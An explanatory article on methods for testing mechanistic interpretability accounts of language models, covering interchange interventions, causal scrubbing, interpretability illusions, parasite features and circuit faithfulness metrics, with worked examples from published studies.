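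This also reduces guessing, though researchers still have to propose the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that they previously had to work out which alignments to test as well, and could miss a structure that was there by testing the wrong ones.

### How Alpaca compares prices

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version of the search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. This version, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The prompt asked the model to answer "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right.

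The four algorithms tested all solve the task perfectly. The first two check the price against the bounds but differ in whether the researcher aligns one check or both. The third finds the midpoint of the bounds and compares the price's distance from it with half the interval's width. The fourth stores the interval as a single value and compares the price with it at the end.

For example, the base might have bounds of \$1.30 and \$8.55 and a price of \$3.50, so the answer is "yes". The source might have bounds of \$4.00 and \$8.00 and a price of \$2.00. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower bound, swapping in the source's value should change the answer to "no", even though the price in the prompt is still within the bounds.

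| Variables swapped | Best interchange intervention accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Above the lower bound? Below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The interval as one value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each bound. The random rotations make the contrast clearer because the two successful accounts start from a lower baseline and still end up higher. The first account is a coarser description of the second, so the two are compatible.

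Training fits the rotation to make interventions succeed, so a high score could come partly from the search itself. Wu and colleagues therefore tested learned rotations in new settings. A rotation trained with the bounds \$5.49 and \$8.49 scored 0.95 with the bounds \$2.51 and \$5.51. Scores were 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". They also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights. Alignments found in that model scored up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always predicting the most common answer, and dropped to zero in the new settings.

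The two-check account remains incomplete. Its best score was 0.88, even on questions that Alpaca answers correctly, so about one intervention in eight did not have the predicted result. Wu and colleagues say that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score would not rule out an algorithm, because the network might store a variable in a non-linear form that no rotation isolates.

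### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2022, takes the opposite approach. A researcher keeps the value of every variable in the account the same and replaces everything else, instead of changing a variable. If the account includes everything that matters, the model should perform as well as before.

The test needs a dataset, a measure of performance (usually the loss) and an account that matches its variables to parts of the network. It starts at the output and works backwards:

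1. Pick a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. Look at each part of the network that feeds into the output.
3. If the account assigns a variable to that part, pick a random input on which the variable has the same value as on the reference. Treat this as the new reference for that part, and repeat the process for whatever feeds into it.
4. If the account treats the part as unimportant, use its activations on a random input. All the unimportant parts that feed into the same component share one random input.
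5. On reaching the start of the network, use the inputs chosen along the way to compute the activations forward to the output, and record the loss.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues illustrate the permitted swaps with a network that takes three numbers. According to the account, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. Component C and the third number do not matter in this account.

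Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7), for which D's variable is true. The procedure might choose (8, 0, 4) for D, because the variable is true there as well. On this input, A's variable is true and B's is false, so A can run on (6, 1, 2), B on (2, 3, 9) and C on any input. Since only the first number matters to A, the other two numbers in A's input can come from another input. The network now receives a mixture of inputs, none of which is the reference, but its output should still match the answer for (5, 6, 7).

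To turn the result into a score, the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* compares three losses:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{network}}} \times 100\%.$$

$L_{\text{network}}$ is the loss of the unchanged network, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling its outputs among the inputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as shuffling does. The score can fall outside this range, so it is not the fraction of the network explained.

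### Balanced brackets

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer Transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. The string "())(" has two of each but is unbalanced, because its second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket left to match.

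In the initial account, two attention heads compared the totals and a third checked the nesting at every position. This account recovered 88% of the loss. The researchers then noticed that the first two heads also responded to strings that start with a closing bracket. Adding this check to the account raised the recovered loss to 93%.

The researchers next added claims about where the heads get their information. A head in the first layer averages over the brackets from each position to the end of the string, which gives the share that are opening brackets. If that share is ever above one half, some bracket never closes. This head also puts some attention on earlier brackets, which they had first assumed it ignored. Correcting for this raised the score of the account of the third head from 77% to 84%.

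| Account | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Heads compare totals and check nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, plus the check on the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding the inputs to the first two heads | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adding the inputs to the third head | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adding both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
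| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The full account's 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed network. The percentage looks high because the network's answers are extremely confident, so shuffling them produces a very high loss. The scrubbed network's accuracy is 82%, slightly better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced".

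### Refining an account of induction

The second application concerned induction heads, which help language models continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "Durs", an induction head attends to the earlier occurrence and copies "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "ley" records that "urs" came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token with these records and copies the token at the matching position.

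*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer language model without MLPs. It splits the account into claims about the induction heads' queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, and their values, which they copy. According to the simple account, the queries and values come only from token embeddings, and the keys come only from the head that copies the previous token.

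This test used a different baseline, in which the induction heads' outputs came from an unrelated text. That change raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each account's score measures how much of this 0.053 gap it closes.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
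| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as looking only at the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first refinement was needed because first-layer heads transform every token in a predictable way, and the induction heads rely on the transformed version. The second was added because the induction heads may respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. The remaining problem was that some first-layer heads attend to other copies of the current token. Their attention varies from text to text, but they copy the same information as if they had attended only to the current token.

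The researchers settled on the last account although it scored lower than the one before it. The previous account had scored higher because it left four heads unscrubbed and so claimed less about them. The test makes more replacements when an account claims more, so a higher score can simply mean that the account is vaguer.

Nobody has established what score is good enough. A few months after publication, one of the method's authors commented under *Causal Scrubbing* that they no longer knew how to interpret the percentages and would rather judge an account by whether it helps with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. In a later comment, an author said the results were mainly negative and had led the group to stop working on interpretability. But another commenter reported that the account of modular addition held up quite well when they tested it with a home-made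 version of causal scrubbing.

### What the two methods test

The adding network illustrates the difference. For the base (1, 2, 3), an interchange intervention can replace $L_1$'s activations with those from (4, 5, 6), and the output should change from 6 to 12. Scrubbing would replace $L_1$'s activations with those from an input with the same $x + y$, such as (3, 0, 8), and $L_2$'s with those from an input with the same $z$, such as (7, 5, 3). The output should then stay at 6.

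Interchange interventions test whether the account predicts new behaviour, while scrubbing tests whether it has left out anything the network needs. Scrubbing is an aggressive test because it can give every route through the network a separate input. If a component feeds two later ones, scrubbing can send each of them a different version of its output, while an ordinary interchange intervention sends both the same one. The test of the full bracket account combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

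But scrubbing barely tests an account that claims almost nothing. If the account is that every component carries the entire input, no two different inputs count as equivalent, so the test makes no swaps and the score is 100%. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method it compares accepts some accounts that another rejects.

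Interchange intervention accuracy checks the output case by case, while scrubbing compares average performance over the whole dataset. Neither method directly checks the values between the intervention and the output.

### How a wrong account can survive scrubbing

Scrubbing uses an account only to decide which swaps to allow, so it cannot distinguish between two accounts that allow the same swaps. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component detects. If they nearly always occur together, choosing the wrong one lowers the score only slightly. The first bracket account left out a check that the heads perform and still recovered 88%. Redwood Research acknowledges this limit and notes that its importance depends on how reliable the account needs to be.

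In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) studied such failures on small computations whose steps they knew. One computation checked whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for two positive numbers. An account in which it checked whether $x_0 > x_1$ passed perfectly, because the two conditions are equivalent. The account treated the whole check as a single step, so it made no claim about the reciprocals.

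Scrubbing can detect the order of steps if the account lists them separately. Scheurer and colleagues built a computation that adds four digits from left to right and tested accounts with all 24 possible orders. The correct order and the one that swaps the first two digits had almost no loss, and the loss grew as the proposed order differed more from the correct one. Similarly, scrubbing could distinguish bubble sort from selection sort only if the account included the intermediate lists.

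Errors can also cancel in the average. Another of their computations adds three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2. Its error is always 2. Suppose an account leaves out the final number. Scrubbing then replaces that number with a random one:

| Original number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
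| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the account recovers 100% of the loss even though the computation does use the final number. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual cases, which would expose the problem. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends the average, arguing that an account required to match every output would also have to explain random noise. Redwood's researchers nevertheless began to look at individual losses too.

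A wrong account can even make performance look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a model is asked for a binary digit that it cannot work out. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always earns 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5 points, and to say "I don't know" in hard ones. If both kinds of round are equally common, this strategy averages 0.25 points overall.

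Suppose a false account claims that the model guesses in easy rounds but gives the right answer in hard ones. For a hard round whose answer is 1, scrubbing allows a swap with any round in which the account predicts the output 1. Half of these are other hard rounds, where the model outputs "I don't know", and half are easy rounds in which the model guessed 1. Such a guess earns 10 points in the hard round because the swap was chosen using the right answer, which the model itself never had. The average for hard rounds therefore rises from 0 to 5, while the average for easy rounds falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The overall average is about 2.6, more than ten times the model's actual average.

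A reader of the appendix raised a related objection. Suppose a network computes $\sin x$, and a researcher measures its squared error on data where the correct answer is always 0. If scrubbing changed the output to $\cos x$, the average error could stay the same, and a test based on that error would accept the account even though the function had changed. One author replied that the measure should fit the question. To explain why the network outputs $\sin x$, the researcher should measure the distance from $\sin x$, and the account would then fail. Comparing outputs directly can also miss errors. A network might compute $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$ with three separate components, and an account that included only the first would match every output.

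The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add details to an account. The combined account allows a swap only if both the original and the additions allow it. If the score then changes considerably, the original left out something important. In the guessing game, an adversary could add that easy and hard rounds are not interchangeable. The model would go back to answering "I don't know" in every hard round, and the average would drop from 2.6 to 0.25. The proposal did not solve the case in which the adversary divides the network's computation into steps that do not fit together with the original account's steps.

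## Can a wrong account pass an intervention test?

A wrong account can also pass an interchange intervention test. The risk is greatest with methods such as Distributed Alignment Search, which adjust the alignment map until swapping activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts. This search can find a swap that has the right effect but controls the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

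### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. For an input $x$, its three hidden neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third neuron carries $x$ to the output. The first also holds $x$ but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, meaning its value is zero for every input.

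Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Swap | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction halfway between the first two neurons | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The base and source differ by 4 in the first neuron. A swap along the halfway direction splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each of the first two neurons. The second neuron is now active, and its weight of 2 raises the output by 4. If we judge by outputs alone, the halfway direction seems to store the input as well as the third neuron does.

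This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues propose removing from the direction the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, then repeating the swap. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the disconnected part.

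They tried this on a task that researchers had already analysed. The prompt introduces Mary and John, then mentions John again and stops just before naming the person he gives something to. GPT-2 Small usually continues with "Mary". The earlier analysis found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues still trained a direction in its neurons to carry the position signal, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They then swapped activations between prompts that introduced the two names in opposite orders.

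| Swap | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

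The preference is the difference between the two names' logits. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

Swapping activity along one direction in the MLP cut the preference almost in half, but swapping every neuron slightly strengthened it. The trained direction had isolated activity that normally cancels out or has no effect. These figures come from sentences with names, places and wording not used in the search, so testing on new inputs did not reveal the problem. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

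The residual stream direction held up much better. Everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the swap. Here, "disconnected" meant the part of the residual stream that three of the later heads cannot read when forming their queries. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects where those heads attend, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

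The same problem appeared when Makelov and colleagues made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They also showed that such swaps are closely related to a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights. This would explain why these edits can work even in layers that do not store the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that only partly affect later layers, so a correct direction can also have a disconnected part.

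For example, the third neuron in the tiny network would fail the check even though it carries the signal. Raising it by 2 while lowering the second neuron by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third neuron's direction is disconnected. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, only 20% of the swap's effect remained.

This figure depends on how one runs the check. Removing part of a direction shortens it. Stretching it back to its original length, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, restores the full effect, but it does the same for the halfway direction. Without stretching, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third neuron does. Neither version of the check identifies the right account in this network.

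Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden layer would make the two directions trade roles. They argue that real Transformers are different because the rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They regard an interchange intervention accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and they point out that a large relative drop in preference can be trivial. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. This objection is weaker for the actual experiment, where the right name started out about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Halving a preference that large is a substantial effect for one component, especially since several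 components contribute to the signal.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to produce the source's answer. An algorithm that always returns the source's answer would fit equally well. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

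The two groups largely agree about where the position signal is in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an accuracy of about 70%, while one in the MLP reached 4%. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The remaining dispute is mostly about what to call the MLP direction. An account in which the MLP passes on the position signal would be wrong about ordinary runs, and swapping the whole MLP is a simple way to detect the error.

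### When any algorithm fits

Because rotations can miss variables stored in a non-linear form, a researcher may want a more complex alignment map, and causal abstraction allows any map that is reversible. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without limits on the map, any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

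- One could number all the possible inputs, as one could number all finite texts.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that would make the network produce each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

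The network that adds three digits shows how the proof works. In principle, a single real number can encode an entire input, so the map can store all three digits in the coordinate assigned to $S = x + y$ and again in a spare coordinate. After the $S$ coordinate is swapped from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), the two coordinates together identify both inputs. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can translate it back into any activations, including ones that make the network output 12. If the proposed variable were $x$ alone, the map could translate it into activations that give 9 instead. Either account would pass every test, because the map supplies activations that make the network output whatever answer the account predicts.

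The proof shows that such a map exists but not that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small networks on a version of the task with two pairs of shapes, using lists of numbers in place of the shapes. When the map was a rotation, interchange intervention accuracy for the two-verdict algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the verdicts were harder to find there. When the map was a trained reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights. But accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

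They then used the name task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With a complex map, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. It also aligned, though less perfectly, with trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, so in practice the problem extends beyond what was proved.

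The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. Accuracy with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

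The maps worked on unseen sentences but failed when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing. New inputs therefore exposed the problem only when they differed enough from the training inputs. Running the same search on an untrained network, as in the Alpaca study, is another useful control.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide when a map is too complex.

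### Joining unrelated directions

Even linear maps can support a false account, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) demonstrates. Its example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) but has no outgoing connections would not change the model's behaviour.

Now take two coordinates, the gender neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Suppose singular subjects have a value of 0 in the number direction, and a value of 1 makes the verb plural. "The man next to the counter" is then at $(-1, 0)$ and "The woman next to the counter" is at $(1, 0)$, and both take "is".

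A rotation can pick out the axis at 45° to both coordinates, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The two sentences differ by $\sqrt2$ along this axis, so swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\,u = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The verb becomes "are". The reverse swap gives $(0, -1)$, which keeps the verb singular. Gender appears to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins two directions that the network uses independently, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output.

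More general linear maps make this easier. A swap of one coordinate changes the base activations $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $h_s$ is the source, $r$ is the direction from which the map reads the difference, and $w$ is the direction in which it writes the change. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same. With a general linear map, they can differ. For example, the map could read from the gender neuron alone, with $r = (1, 0)$, and write along $w = (1, 3)$. The same swap would then give $(1, 6)$, a much stronger push towards the plural.

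Sutter and colleagues prove that this works under fairly mild conditions. Suppose that the two groups of inputs are at least $D$ apart along the separating direction, and that members of the same group differ by at most $s$. Suppose also that a push of $P$ along the steering direction is always enough to produce the desired output, while a push smaller than $g$ never changes the output. If the two directions are at right angles, a map that writes $\lambda$ units of steering for every unit it reads will succeed whenever

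$$\frac{P}{D} < \lambda < \frac{g}{s}.$$

Swaps between groups then change the output, but swaps within a group do not. Such a $\lambda$ exists if the network separates the groups cleanly enough. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations. Their conditions are stricter because a rotation cannot amplify the difference.

The argument also holds only if the network's output matches the algorithm's when nothing has been swapped. The gender account fails this check because it predicts "are" for the woman's sentence and the model outputs "is", but a more plausible account could pass.

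### Parasites in language models

The first experiment looked for the gender account in a real model, Pythia-1b, without adding a neuron. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. On sentence pairs held out from training, swapping the subject's gender under this map strongly affected whether the verb was singular or plural, more than it did under rotations alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swaps multiplied the odds of the targeted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so rotations alone may find parasites too.

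Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, but researchers had proposed the account tested in the second experiment, which concerns two-digit addition. According to this account, the model adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately and uses a "carry" variable to record whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If this account is right, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

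Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations could not locate a carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible map could, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% on held-out sums. This result meets the standard of high interchange intervention accuracy on separate test examples, which Wu and colleagues had found that the GPT-2 experiment did not meet.

Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. A carry worth 3 makes no sense in addition, but every one of these maps also reached at least 96.6%. The success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

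They also moved activations to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates that the search had found, and recorded how the output changed. For both the gender and the carry accounts, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For comparison, they fitted a map to ordinary number agreement, which Pythia-1b does perform. There, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, and the same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

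Finally, they removed the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The model evidently does not depend on the plane, but this result alone is not decisive because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

None of these checks is a complete test for parasites. A right angle between the separating and steering directions suggests that they are unrelated, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated directions can also lie at other angles. They have no general definition of when two directions operate independently inside a network. Their results also do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, because the model might store one in a non-linear form.

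Checking for a disconnected part, as Makelov and colleagues proposed, would not be enough either, because in a parasite the separating direction may have a real use elsewhere in the model and the steering direction may be active in ordinary runs. Testing on new words may not help either. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made a review's topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama judged it positive or negative, and the effect carried over to words that were not used in the search.

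A tester therefore also needs evidence that the joined directions interact when nobody intervenes. For the position signal in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues showed which heads write to the residual stream direction and that later heads read from almost the same direction. A successful swap does not show that the model itself has such a connection, because the alignment map can create one.

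## What do circuit faithfulness scores measure?

The tests so far change a particular quantity and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. With larger models, researchers often test a broader claim, that a small circuit carries out a behaviour without the rest of the network. To test it, they ablate everything else and measure the circuit's faithfulness score. The best-known example is a circuit for the name task that Makelov and colleagues used in their experiments on dormant pathways.

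### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is Mary, the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

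The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues attributed it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it was |
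| Induction | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that influence where those heads attend, and so on.

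The account also predicts more errors when both names are repeated, since the model would rely on detecting a repeated name. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence instead repeated "John", the name that was already repeated, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

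### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. They write $F(C)$ for the average margin when everything outside $C$ is ablated. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that contain three different names. These averages keep the information that a name should come next but remove which name it should be. They ablated only attention heads and left all the MLPs running.

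Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the margin.

Completeness requires the two to stay close when the same components are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough for the task. A circuit with only one copy would be faithful. But if a researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works.

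Minimality requires every component to matter. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is necessary because a component with a backup can look useless until the backup is gone too.

The circuit did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's margin. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the margin. They also tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's margin, so it would have looked better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone. But removing whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

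*An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* shows that the formulas for evaluating circuits do not always capture the ideas behind them. In one example, component A performs a task alone, while two other components always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. Removing only one of the two ruins the answer, so both pass the minimality test, although removing them together changes nothing. A circuit of A and the +1 component counts as incomplete, but removing the +1 component makes it complete.

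### What an average hides

Because $F$ is an average over prompts, large errors can cancel, as they can in causal scrubbing. Suppose the model's margin is always 4, and a circuit has a margin of 8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 4, so it scores 100%. But its margin differs from the model's on every prompt, and on half of them it gives the two names equal probability.

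Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found wide variation of this kind in the indirect-object circuit. Scores for individual prompts were often far apart, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A score can be that high when the model's margin is close to zero. If the model's margin is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000% on that prompt.

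The score also depends on the order of the calculation. For example, if the model has margins of 6 and 2 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 5 and 3, averaging the margins first gives 4 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 83% and 150%, which average to 117%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave the circuit substantially higher scores.

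### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation itself while keeping the circuit the same.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Resample activations instead of averaging them | Lower |
| Make no distinction between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more sentences for the mean ablation | Higher |
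| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions. The version of the test that best matches this description gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that this result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

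Even the 87% depends partly on how many sentences were averaged. In a post also called *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues report that averaging over about four sentences reproduces the 87%, while larger samples give higher scores. They suspect that an average over a few sentences still favours particular wrong names, and that averaging over more removes the information about names more cleanly.

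Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit is made of connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices determine what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation deletes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the components that work this out. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Both tests are reasonable, but they require the circuit to solve different tasks, and a score means little unless the researcher also reports which ablation was used.

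### When the rest of the network compensates

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a component can do important work in ordinary runs and still seem unimportant when ablated.

The backups provide only part of the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to two negative heads, which normally lower the correct name's logit but lower it less when the name movers no longer promote that name.

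Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in language models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, the amount that its output itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing compensated, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount. They therefore define

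$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair for many attention heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore have no simple correction to apply to an ablation result.

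Perhaps 30% of the effect comes from the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the normalisation scales up everything that remains, even if no other component changes its behaviour.

Niels and Iván point out that a complete circuit has to include every backup head. This requirement is debatable because backup heads act only after the model is damaged. An account that aims to predict the effects of ablation must include them, but an account of what the model does on ordinary inputs could leave them out.

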